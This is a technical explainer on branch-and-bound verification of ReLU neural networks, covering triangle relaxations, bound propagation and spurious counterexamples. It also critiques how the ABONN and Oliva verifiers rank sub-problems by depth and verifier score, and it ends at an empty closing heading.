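# Using approximate counterexamples to guide branch-and-bound search in neural network verification

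## Neural network verification and branch and bound

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. It can end with a proof or with a counterexample, an input on which the network misbehaves. Engineers want such proofs for networks that advise pilots or recognise obstacles on a road, because testing sample inputs cannot rule out faults on other inputs. Most modern verifiers use branch and bound, a search that splits a hard problem into easier ones and runs a fast approximate method on each. When the fast method fails to settle a problem, it still produces a numerical bound and an input that may be a counterexample, and researchers now use both to decide where to search next.

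Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN in first place. This tool combines branch and bound with bounds computed quickly on graphics processors.

### Networks, properties and the margin

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active if its input z is zero or more, in which case it outputs z, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs 0.

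To verify a network, a user must specify an input region and which outputs are acceptable. The property to verify is that every input in the region produces an acceptable output. The standard case is local robustness of an image classifier. For an image x0 that the network labels as a seven and a small number ε, the region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel in x0 by at most ε. The property holds if the network labels all of these images as sevens.

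The margin turns this into a question about one number. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. If c is the label of x0 and N_i(x) is the score for label i, the margin is

m(x) = min over i ≠ c of ( N_c(x) − N_i(x) ),

the lead of the original label over its closest rival. It is positive exactly when the network still answers c. An input in the region with a margin of zero or less is a real counterexample, and one is enough to refute the property.

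The same formulation covers properties other than robustness. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or", can be encoded as a few extra layers at the end of the network, so that a single output again determines whether the property holds. Verifying any such property then means checking whether the smallest value of m over the region is positive.

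### An example with two neurons

A very small network is enough to follow the algorithms by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and its margin is

m(x) = 3 + 0.75·x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The margin m is 3 at the centre of the square, 3.75 at (−1, 1) and 0.25 at (1, −1). These values are all positive, but they don't prove that m is positive at the infinitely many other points in the square.

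The term 0.75·x2 reaches the output directly. A strictly layered network would pass it through a third neuron, ReLU(x2 + 1), whose input is never negative in the square, so this neuron would always be active and would cause no difficulty. The inputs to the two neurons in the formula, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, can each take any value from −2 to 2. A neuron whose input can be either positive or negative within the region is called unstable, and unstable neurons are the only source of difficulty in verification.

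Once the signs of both inputs are fixed, the ReLUs disappear and the margin is an ordinary linear function:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 3 − 3·x1 − 0.25·x2 |
| ≥ 0 | < 0 | 3 − 2·x1 − 1.25·x2 |
| < 0 | ≥ 0 | 3 − x1 + 1.75·x2 |
| < 0 | < 0 | 3 + 0.75·x2 |

Minimizing a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Checking the example exactly therefore requires solving four linear programs, one for each row.

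### Why an exact check is hard

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of sign patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks with 300 ReLU neurons each for an airborne collision avoidance system. In the worst case, each network has 2^300 sign patterns, or roughly 2 × 10^90.

Complexity theory suggests that avoiding this enumeration is hard in general. Katz and colleagues stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time polynomial in its size. The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

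Katz and colleagues had proposed showing that a solution is quick to check by guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired the argument by guessing which neurons are active and using a linear program to find the input. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty lies in choosing which neurons are active, even though the input region may be continuous and have hundreds of dimensions.

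Verification can still work in practice. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the neurons, and they proved several properties of the collision avoidance networks. But because the problem is hard in the worst case, any complete method will fail to finish on some instances, and its success depends heavily on how it divides its time.

### Relaxing an unstable neuron

An approximate verifier gives up exactness for speed. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that allows every input-output pair the neuron can produce and some that it cannot. The usual choice for a single neuron is the triangle relaxation, which Bunel and colleagues credit to Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017).

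Suppose the neuron's input z lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. On a graph, the true output runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The triangle has these three points as its corners. Its upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

output ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower edges are the two pieces of the ReLU, output ≥ 0 and output ≥ z. Fast verifiers usually keep only one lower line, output ≥ α·z, where the slope α can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Every such line is valid because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe α as a parameter that can be optimised, and α,β-CROWN adjusts it by gradient ascent to maximise the final bound on the margin.

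In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so both have the upper line

output ≤ 2·(z + 2) / 4 = z/2 + 1.

This line meets the true ReLU at z = −2 and z = 2 and lies above it in between. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to 1. (In general, the widest gap is −l·u/(u − l), also at z = 0.) Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so overestimating their outputs makes the margin too small. Where x1 + x2 = 0, the relaxation may subtract up to 2 from the margin for the first neuron alone, while the real network subtracts nothing for that neuron. Only the upper lines matter here, though a lower line would matter for a neuron that enters with a plus sign.

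For the first hidden layer, the verifier can compute the bounds l and u with simple interval arithmetic. For example, the sum of two numbers between −1 and 1 lies between −2 and 2. For later layers, the verifier derives the bounds from the relaxed earlier layers, so looseness early in the network widens the triangles in later layers.

With every unstable neuron relaxed, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, called the verifier score and written p̂. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, call the same quantity the verifier assessment. A positive p̂ proves the property, because the relaxation contains the real network's behaviour and the real margin therefore cannot be lower than the bound. If p̂ is negative, the network may violate the property, or the triangle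 relaxations may be too loose. Along with a negative score, the verifier can return the input x̂ where its bound is lowest. If the real network handles x̂ correctly, x̂ is a spurious counterexample.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound removes false alarms by making the relaxation exact one neuron at a time. The method comes from optimisation and dates back to 1960. Bunel and colleagues introduced it as a general framework for neural network verification and showed that earlier verifiers, Reluplex among them, were special cases. Their version looks for the minimum margin and keeps an upper and a lower bound on it. A verifier needs only the sign of that minimum, which simplifies the loop:

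1. Take a sub-problem from the list of open ones. At the start the list holds just the original problem.
2. Run the approximate verifier on it. If p̂ is positive, the property holds throughout this sub-problem, which needs no further work.
3. If p̂ is not positive, run the real network on the returned input x̂. If m(x̂) ≤ 0, then x̂ is a real counterexample and the search stops: the property is false.
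4. If x̂ is spurious, choose an unstable neuron and split. One new sub-problem adds the constraint that the neuron's input is at least zero, the other that it is negative. Put both on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty. The property is then proved.

The test in step 3 takes one pass through the network, far less computation than a bound requires. It also doesn't rely on the verifier being correct. When tools disagree in the competition, the organisers likewise place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation and run its input through the network themselves.

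Step 4 tightens the relaxation. Suppose the search splits the example on the sign of x1 + x2. The term −2·ReLU(x1 + x2) equals −2·(x1 + x2) where the sum is at least zero and vanishes where it is negative, so each sub-problem has only one of the two triangles left. Each sub-problem covers two rows of the table above. The new constraint also cuts away part of the square, which can narrow the bounds on other neurons if the verifier is built to use it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that simple bound propagation treats each neuron separately and cannot carry the split constraint through the network. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a set of multipliers that bring the constraint into the calculation.

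A search can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of one input. Bunel and colleagues found this highly effective on small networks with few inputs. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so halving the range of one changes very little. Ferrari and colleagues (2022) therefore consider only splits on ReLU neurons in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. The sub-problems that matter for guided search also come mostly from ReLU splits.

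Zhang and colleagues trace a complete run on a small network of their own. The first call to the approximate verifier gives a score of −2.1 and a false alarm. Splitting the problem produces two sub-problems with scores of −1.8 and −2, both with false alarms. Splitting each of these gives four more. Two of them score 0.4 and need no further work, one scores −0.3 with a false alarm, and the last scores −1.4 with an input that violates the property. The search stops after seven calls.

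### What the search guarantees

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question correctly. An approximate verifier on its own is sound but not complete, since it may be unable to prove a true property. An attack, which follows the network's gradients to look for a real counterexample, can refute a property but can't replace a verifier, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The field takes wrong answers seriously, and in 2026 the competition awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

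Branch and bound is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. It is sound because the two halves of a split together cover the sub-problem they replace, so proving the property on every remaining sub-problem proves it on the whole region. It is complete because the number of neurons is finite. In the worst case, the search splits on every unstable neuron, which leaves a set of linear problems like the rows of the table. These have no relaxation error, so a verifier that solves them exactly returns either a proof or a real counterexample. Neither property depends on the order in which the search visits the sub-problems.

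Papers do not all use "completeness" in the same way. In their proof that branch and bound is sound and complete, Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that every violation the search reports is real. This is weaker than the usual requirement, because a program that never reported anything would meet it. They separately state that the search always ends with a verdict in finite time, and with that addition their result amounts to completeness in the usual sense.

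### Two decisions left open

The designer of the loop must choose two rules. The search order, which Bunel and colleagues call the search strategy, determines which open sub-problem to take in step 1, and affects only when the verifier reaches each sub-problem. The branching rule determines which neuron to split on in step 4, and therefore which sub-problems are created.

Both choices matter because a verifier has time to compute only a limited number of bounds. On one image classifier with 4,804 activation nodes, Bunel and colleagues needed more than two seconds to solve each linear program and allowed an hour per property, so they could solve fewer than 1,800 programs for each property. Current tools are far faster and process thousands of sub-problems in parallel on GPUs, but the number of possible sub-problems still grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

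In the seven-call run above, the search opened sub-problems in the order it created them. Zhang and colleagues show that it would have saved two calls by splitting the sub-problem with the score of −2 before its sibling. They present this first-come, first-served order as the classic form of branch and bound. Some verifiers do use it, but the 2019 implementation by Bunel and colleagues always took the sub-problem with the smallest lower bound. Using the score to choose the next sub-problem is therefore as old as the framework itself, and a plain queue is a weaker baseline than the 2019 code.

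Bunel and colleagues offer direct evidence that the branching rule matters. Two of their verifiers for the collision avoidance networks differed only in how they chose which input to split. One halved the longest side of the input region, while the other estimated which split would raise the lower bound most. The estimate accounted for a significant part of the difference in performance between their methods. The choice also matters when splitting neurons, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of ReLU as decisive for how quickly the search converges. Many branching rules rank neurons by the width of their input range or by an estimate of how far a split would improve the bound over the whole sub-problem. Li and colleagues object that such rules do not use the input at which the relaxation has just failed, which shows where the relaxation is too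 loose.

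## How an approximate verifier produces a counterexample

An approximate verifier performs a single minimisation, which gives both the score p̂ (the minimum) and the suspect input x̂ (where the minimum occurs). Some verifiers solve the whole relaxation with a linear programming solver. Others first reduce it to one linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box has a simple formula. The two approaches can give different scores and inputs, and the second requires far less computation.

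### Solving a linear program

The first approach gives each relaxed neuron a variable for its output, which can take any value inside the triangle. In the two-neuron example, let y1 be the output of the neuron with input x1 + x2, and y2 the output of the neuron with input x1 − x2. The verifier then solves

minimise 3 + 0.75·x2 − 2·y1 − y2

subject to

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2, and y1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
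- y2 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ x1 − x2, and y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

The lowest value is p̂ = −1.75, at x̂ = (1, −1), with y1 = 1 and y2 = 2. The error is in y1, because the real neuron receives an input of 0 at x̂ and outputs 0, not 1.

Zhang and colleagues use a verifier of this kind and solve its linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial package, on an eight-core processor.

### Minimising a linear bound over a box

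The second approach, bound propagation, removes the neuron variables before minimising. CROWN is the best-known version and the basis of α,β-CROWN. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) divides the calculation for α-CROWN, the version with adjustable slopes, into three steps. The verifier computes the range of each neuron's input, replaces the ReLUs with a linear lower bound, and substitutes backwards until only the network's input remains.

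The verifier uses the upper line for a neuron with a negative coefficient and the lower line α·z for one with a positive coefficient. Both coefficients in the example are negative, so both neurons get their upper lines:

3 + 0.75·x2 − 2·((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = −1.5·x1 + 0.25·x2.

The constants happen to cancel. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer and ends with a function w·x + b that is never above the real margin.

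Minimising this function takes no search, because each coordinate contributes separately. Li and colleagues write the rule as follows, where coordinate k ranges from l_k to u_k:

x̂_k = l_k if w_k ≥ 0, and x̂_k = u_k if w_k < 0.

In the example, w1 = −1.5 puts x1 at its upper end and w2 = 0.25 puts x2 at its lower end, which again gives (1, −1) and −1.75. For an image x0 whose pixels may each change by at most ε, the score is

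p̂ = w·x0 + b − ε·(|w1| + … + |wn|).

The same calculation works for boxes with sides of different lengths. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) handles them by separating the positive coefficients from the negative ones.

### When the two approaches disagree

The results match in the example because both neurons have negative coefficients, for which both approaches use the same upper line. They can differ when a coefficient is positive. Consider a network with one neuron on the same square:

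m(x) = 1 − (x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2).

Its margin is never below 1, and the linear program proves this because it keeps both lower edges of the triangle. Bound propagation must use a single slope α. With α = 0, the bound is 1 − (x1 + x2), which gives a score of −1 at (1, 1). With α = 1, it is 1 + 2·(x1 + x2), which gives −3 at (−1, −1). With α = 1/3, the terms cancel and the bound is 1 everywhere, which proves the property. A bad slope can therefore cause a false alarm that the linear program avoids, and changing the slope can move the suspect input to the opposite corner.

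Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that each linear bound corresponds to a feasible solution of the linear program's dual, a companion maximisation problem whose values never exceed the original minimum. With the same ranges for the hidden neurons, bound propagation therefore can't give a higher score than the linear program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that bound propagation reaches the same score with the best choice of its adjustable parameters.

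Bound propagation can even do better than the linear program if the ranges of the hidden neurons can change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that a linear program must treat these ranges as fixed. Bound propagation can adjust slopes in earlier layers to narrow the ranges, which tightens the triangles in later layers. In one of their tests, this soon gave a better bound than the original linear program.

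The linear program and the best linear bound can give the same score but different inputs. If the linear program's best input lies strictly between the two ends of some coordinate's range, the best linear bound has a coefficient of zero for that coordinate. Every value in the range is then equally good, and the rule above picks the lower end. In practice, the verifier stops adjusting the slopes after a limited number of steps, so the coefficient may instead be a tiny number whose sign means little. The suspect input is therefore less reliable than the score.

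### What each approach costs

Linear programs take a lot of computation because a verifier has to solve so many of them. To get the tightest possible result, Salman and colleagues solved programs for the range of every hidden neuron as well as for the final margin. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. Most verifiers based on linear programming compute the ranges with a faster method and solve only the final program exactly, but they still have to solve one program for each sub-problem.

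The extra precision removes only some of the false alarms. Salman and colleagues tested a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with ε = 0.03. Using a fast linear bound with slopes set by a fixed rule, they could not rule out an error for 75.85% of test images. Exact linear programs reduced this to 65.70%. An exact solver with a time limit reduced it further to 48.67%, so many of the alarms from the linear programs were also false.

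Bound propagation suits GPUs because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications and uses the same steps for every sub-problem, so a verifier can process hundreds of sub-problems together. Linear programming solvers usually run on the CPU and are hard to parallelise this way. Xu and colleagues report that computing their bounds, including the time spent adjusting slopes, was one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. In 2020, they processed up to 400 sub-problems at once. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can now handle tens of thousands at once when the search splits the input box.

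The experiments by Wang and colleagues give an idea of the combined effect. On the smallest of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a verifier based on linear programs averaged about 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds per property. Their GPU verifier used the same branching rule and averaged about 509,600 branches in 226 seconds. That is roughly 2,250 branches per second, compared with one every 2.3 seconds. The comparison is rough because they took the older verifier's results from its developers instead of rerunning it on the same machine. It also covers only speed, and a verifier with looser bounds may need more branches to prove the same property.

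Once the verifier has w, it only needs to check the sign of each coefficient to find x̂. Li and colleagues chose this closed form for DRG-BaB, their method for deciding where to split, because solving a linear program for each of thousands of sub-problems would delay the GPU. They also considered using an attack to find x̂, but a failed attack returns an input that satisfies the property, which does not show where the relaxation goes wrong.

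They describe the closed form as having zero overhead, which is a slight overstatement. On a digit-recognition benchmark where most instances needed no splitting, their method was at least as fast as the standard branching rule on only 44% of instances. They attribute the slowdown to the extra work of constructing x̂ and measuring the relaxation errors at that point.

### The false alarm in the example

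At x̂ = (1, −1) the first neuron receives 0 and the second receives 2. The real margin is

3 − 0.75 − 2·0 − 2 = 0.25.

The network behaves acceptably there, so the counterexample is spurious. But the property is still false, because at (1, 1) the neurons receive 2 and 0, and the real margin is 3 + 0.75 − 4 − 0 = −0.25. The verifier correctly indicated a possible violation but returned the wrong corner of the square.

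The relaxation error at each neuron explains why. For a neuron with an upper line, the error at an input z is the height of that line above the real output:

e(z) = u·(z − l)/(u − l) − ReLU(z).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the example gives:

| Input | Linear bound | Real margin | Error, neuron with input x1 + x2 | Error, neuron with input x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
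| (1, 1) | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, the real margin exceeds the linear bound by twice the first neuron's error plus the second's, because the neurons enter the margin with coefficients −2 and −1. The bound is therefore 2 too low at (1, −1) and 1 too low at (1, 1). The real margin is only 0.5 lower at (1, 1), so the larger error at (1, −1) gives that corner the lower bound.

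### What a spurious counterexample tells the search

A spurious counterexample provides three kinds of information that can guide the rest of the search.

The score p̂ limits how badly the property can fail, because no input in the region can have a margin below it. The lowest margin can't be above the margin measured at x̂. In the example, the lowest margin must therefore lie between −1.75 and 0.25, and it is actually −0.25. A search can also compare the scores of sub-problems to decide which to examine first.

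Even when x̂ isn't a real violation, it may be close to one, so a verifier can start a gradient search from it. In the example, both corners have x1 = 1, so changing x2 from −1 to 1 leads from the false counterexample to a real one.

The errors at x̂ show which neurons caused the false alarm. In the example, the neuron with input x1 + x2 causes the whole gap of 2. In deeper networks too, the gap between the real margin and the linear bound is the sum of each neuron's error times the size of its coefficient. For neurons with positive coefficients, the error is the distance from the real output down to the lower line. The verifier already has the coefficients from bound propagation, and it gets each neuron's real input when it runs the network on x̂.

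These errors are not always larger for neurons with wider ranges. Li and colleagues describe two neurons with equal influence on the margin, one with a range from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. At a spurious counterexample where their inputs are 8 and 0, the upper line is too high by 1 for the wide neuron and by 2 for the narrow one. A rule that splits the neuron with the widest range would choose the one that contributes less to the spurious counterexample.

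### Suspect inputs outside their own sub-problem

Splitting on a neuron adds a constraint such as x1 + x2 < 0, which cuts the input box diagonally, so the sub-problem's input region is usually no longer a box. Basic bound propagation ignores such constraints and still minimises over the whole box, so it may return an input outside the sub-problem.

In the one-neuron network, a verifier with α fixed at 0 fails to prove the property and splits the neuron. In the half where x1 + x2 is negative, the margin is 1 − (x1 + x2), which is always above 1. But the minimum of this expression over the whole square is −1, at (1, 1), which is outside that half and has a real margin of 5. The gap of 6 comes entirely from a neuron that the search has already split, so no further split can remove it. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound is incomplete if it relies only on bounds of this kind, and their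 verifier calls a linear programming solver when it gets stuck.

Wang and colleagues include the constraint in the bound using multipliers β. Here they would add β·(x1 + x2), with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive in the sub-problem, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the sum equals 1 everywhere, which proves the sub-problem. But the minimisation still covers the whole box, so x̂ may violate the constraint even when the score accounts for it. A linear program enforces the constraint exactly for neurons in the first hidden layer. For later layers, it enforces the constraint only on the relaxed values, and the real network may give the neuron an input of the opposite sign.

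A suspect input outside its sub-problem can still refute the original property, because it is still inside the original region. Suppose the search splits the two-neuron example on x1 − x2. In the half where x1 − x2 is negative, the linear bound is 1 − x1 − 0.25·x2, which reaches its minimum of −0.25 at (1, 1). This input is just outside the half, since x1 − x2 is 0 there. Its real margin is also −0.25, so it refutes the property and the search can stop.

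If the input is spurious, it is less useful because its real margin is no longer an upper bound on the sub-problem's minimum, and its relaxation errors are measured at a point outside the sub-problem's region.

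## Scoring sub-problems by how likely they are to contain a violation

To reach a violation early, a search needs to rank its open sub-problems. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the verifier ABONN in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, developed the verifier Oliva. Both verifiers use the same formula for the ranking, which the teams call counterexample potentiality. They change only the search order, not the approximate verifier or the branching rule, but they choose the next sub-problem from the ranking in different ways.

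### The formula

The depth of a sub-problem is the number of splits between it and the original problem. For a sub-problem with depth d, verifier score p̂ and suspect input x̂, the potentiality is

- −∞ if p̂ is positive, because the sub-problem is proved
- +∞ if p̂ is negative and x̂ is a real counterexample
- λ·d/K + (1 − λ)·p̂/p̂min otherwise.

K is the total number of ReLU neurons in the network. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5 in both verifiers.

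Neither paper defines p̂min. Both state that the finite values lie between 0 and 1, so p̂min must be the lowest score among the sub-problems being compared. If splitting never lowers a score, the original problem has the lowest score. p̂/p̂min is then the fraction of that negative score that remains after the splits.

In the seven-call run described earlier, the first two halves have ratios of 1.8/2.1 = 0.86 and 2/2.1 = 0.95. Both halves have depth 1, so their depth terms are equal and the search visits the half with −2 first. In a similar example, Fukuda and colleagues start from −2.7 and get halves with −2.52 and −2.65. The difference is about 5% of the original score, but it decides the order, and the real counterexample turns up below the half with −2.65.

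### The reasons behind the two terms

The argument for using depth to rank sub-problems is that fewer neurons are still relaxed after many splits, so if the verifier still returns a negative score, a real violation is more likely to be the cause.

The argument for p̂ is that a sub-problem with a very negative score is far from being proved, and so may be close to being violated. This requires a link between the verifier's bound and the network's actual behavior. Zhang and colleagues provide one by assuming that the verifier is monotone, which means that if one set of real network outputs lies inside another, the verifier's enlarged version of the smaller set lies inside its enlarged version of the larger one.

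The assumption is reasonable when comparing a sub-problem with the problem it was split from. A split adds a constraint, and adding a constraint can't lower a linear program's minimum. A verifier that picks its slopes by a fixed rule can still give the sub-problem a lower score, since a slightly narrower range may switch a neuron to a worse slope. But the original problem's bound is still valid for the sub-problem, so the verifier can keep the higher of the two scores.

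The terms tend to conflict because scores rise towards zero as the search goes deeper, so a sub-problem that gains on depth tends to lose on p̂. The same group discusses this conflict in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, a paper on a related verifier called Olive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues admit there that it is hard to say which of two sub-problems is more likely to hold a counterexample when each leads on one attribute. They describe potentiality as a partial order, which can leave such pairs unranked. ABONN and Oliva instead add the attributes together, so every pair gets a ranking, and λ determines that ranking when the attributes disagree.

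### A low score can mean a loose bound

The search has to choose between separate parts of the input region, and monotonicity helps much less with that than with comparing a problem to its own sub-problem. The search rarely has to make the second comparison, because splitting a problem replaces it with its sub-problems.

The two-neuron example shows why. Suppose the search splits on the second neuron, whose input is x1 − x2. In either half, the input to the first neuron can still take any value from −2 to 2, so its triangle stays the same. Solvers treat the strict inequality x1 − x2 < 0 as ≤ 0, which means that both halves include the corner (1, 1). The results are:

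| | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound | 1 − 2·x1 + 0.75·x2 | 1 − x1 − 0.25·x2 |
| Verifier score p̂ | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| Suspect input x̂ | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Real margin at x̂ | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Lowest real margin | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Highest real margin | 3 | 3.75 |

The scores differ by a factor of seven, although the worst violation is the same in both halves. In general,

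p̂ = lowest real margin − looseness of the bound,

where the looseness is never negative. It is 1.5 in the half with x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and zero in the other half. A ranking by p̂ can't separate the two quantities, so it may favour a sub-problem merely because the verifier handles it badly.

The example also violates the monotonicity assumption as the papers state it. The real margins in the half with x1 − x2 ≥ 0 run from −0.25 to 3, which lies inside the other half's range of −0.25 to 3.75. A monotone verifier would have to score the smaller range at least as high as the larger one, but the linear program with triangle relaxations scores it much lower. Oliva uses this type of relaxation, so the objection applies to ordinary verifiers too.

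The depth term makes this slightly worse. The half with x1 − x2 ≥ 0 has the same score and suspect input as the original problem, because the second neuron contributed no error at (1, −1), so the split did not remove the false alarm. Yet with K = 2 and λ = 0.5, the potentiality rises from 0.5 for the original problem to 0.75 for this half, because the depth term counts splits whether or not they tighten the bound.

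In this small case, the mistake doesn't slow the search. Both verifiers evaluate the two halves as soon as they split a problem, and (1, 1) is a real counterexample, so the half containing it immediately gets a score of +∞ and the search ends. In a deep network, the suspect inputs in both halves will often be spurious, and the verifiers would then explore the half with the looser bound first.

p̂ can still be a useful guide. A real violation lowers the score, and if the looseness is similar across sub-problems, ranking them by p̂ will give nearly the same order as ranking them by real margin. Neither paper measures how often the higher-ranked of two sub-problems was the one with a violation, so the evidence for the ranking comes from running times.

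### How much depth counts

The number of neurons in the denominator makes the depth term very small. One of the networks in both papers has 6,244 ReLUs. At depth 12 and λ = 0.5, the depth term is

0.5 × 12 / 6,244 ≈ 0.001,

while the term for p̂ can be as large as 0.5. With equal weights, a lead of 12 levels is worth the same as a lead in p̂ of 0.19% of p̂min. The verifier score therefore decides almost every comparison.

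Depth has more influence in small networks and when the search has gone much further down one branch than another. The table gives the lead in p̂, as a percentage of p̂min, that a lead in depth can outweigh at λ = 0.5 for four of Oliva's test networks:

| ReLUs in the network | 12 levels deeper | 100 levels deeper |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.3% | 19.5% |
| 1,024 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 3,172 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
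| 6,244 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Whether one open sub-problem gets 100 levels deeper than another depends on the shape of the search tree, which records each sub-problem and the halves it was split into. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the trees their breadth-first baseline built had between 50 and 1,000 sub-problems. A balanced tree with 1,000 sub-problems is only about nine levels deep. A lopsided one, in which the verifier immediately proves one half of every split, is about 500 levels deep, but it has only one open branch at a time, so there is nothing to rank. Depth affects the order only if the search goes far down one branch while shallow sub-problems elsewhere remain open. A guided search can produce such trees, and the depth term then favors staying in the same branch.

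K is also larger than any depth a search is likely to reach. Neurons whose sign is already fixed never need splitting, so the greatest possible depth is the number of unstable neurons, which is usually well below the total. Dividing by that number, or by the greatest depth reached so far, would give depth a substantial effect on the score at λ = 0.5. When dividing by K in a large network, λ has to be close to 1 for depth to have such an effect. At λ = 0.99, a lead of 12 levels in the network with 6,244 ReLUs counts as much as a difference in p̂ of 19% of p̂min.

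### What happens when the weight changes

At the two extremes of λ, the formula reduces to search orders that are much older than either verifier. With λ = 0, the sub-problem with the lowest verifier score ranks highest, which is the order Bunel and colleagues used in 2019. With λ = 1, only the sign of p̂ matters, and undecided sub-problems are ranked by depth alone. A greedy search then always takes the deepest open sub-problem, which is ordinary depth-first search. The two halves of a split have equal depth, and Oliva breaks such ties at random.

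Zhang and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 1 with the greedy version of Oliva on 25 problems for the network with 6,244 ReLUs. The average speedup over a baseline that takes sub-problems in order of arrival was between 3.39 and 4.69, depending on λ. It rose slightly from λ = 0 to a peak at λ = 0.5, then fell. They concluded that both attributes help to guide the search and that tuning λ is important.

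A large part of the speedup may also come from going deep instead of finishing each level first. No value of λ gave an average speedup below 3.39, so depth-first search must have achieved at least 72% of the best average without using the size of p̂. If no sub-problem can be proved early, a breadth-first search has to bound 4,095 sub-problems before it starts on depth 12, while a depth-first search gets there after about 25. By then, 12 relaxations are exact, and the suspect input is more likely to be a real counterexample.

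The search can also go deep at λ = 0, for a reason that has little to do with violations. When a split leaves the bound unchanged in one half, as in the two-neuron example, that half keeps the lowest score, so the search splits it next. Much of the advantage at both extremes may therefore come from the weakness of the breadth-first baseline.

The peak at λ = 0.5 is harder to explain by the formula, because between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 the depth term in this network can change the order of two sub-problems only when their scores are almost equal or their depths are very different. The peak could also be due to chance. Increasing the speedup on one of the 25 problems by 32.5 would raise the average from 3.39 to 4.69, and individual speedups on this network reached 68.

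The paper describes the sample as a random 20% of the problems, but 25 problems is about 13% of the 196 for this network. The baseline had solved 13 of the 25, compared with 40 of the full 196, so problems that were easy for the baseline are overrepresented. A convincing test would run plain depth-first search and plain lowest-score-first search on all five of Oliva's networks and report the results next to those of the mixed formula.

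Fukuda and colleagues also found that λ = 0.5 worked best in all three of their comparisons for ABONN, and concluded that both attributes are closely tied to the presence of counterexamples. However, ABONN also adds a bonus to the potentiality of branches it has rarely explored, and this bonus doesn't depend on λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 therefore halves the term for p̂ but not the bonus. In a network with thousands of neurons, where the depth term is negligible, this has the same effect on the choice of branch as doubling the bonus. The improvement may therefore come from more exploration, in which case it is only weak evidence that depth matters.

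### Other ways to rank sub-problems

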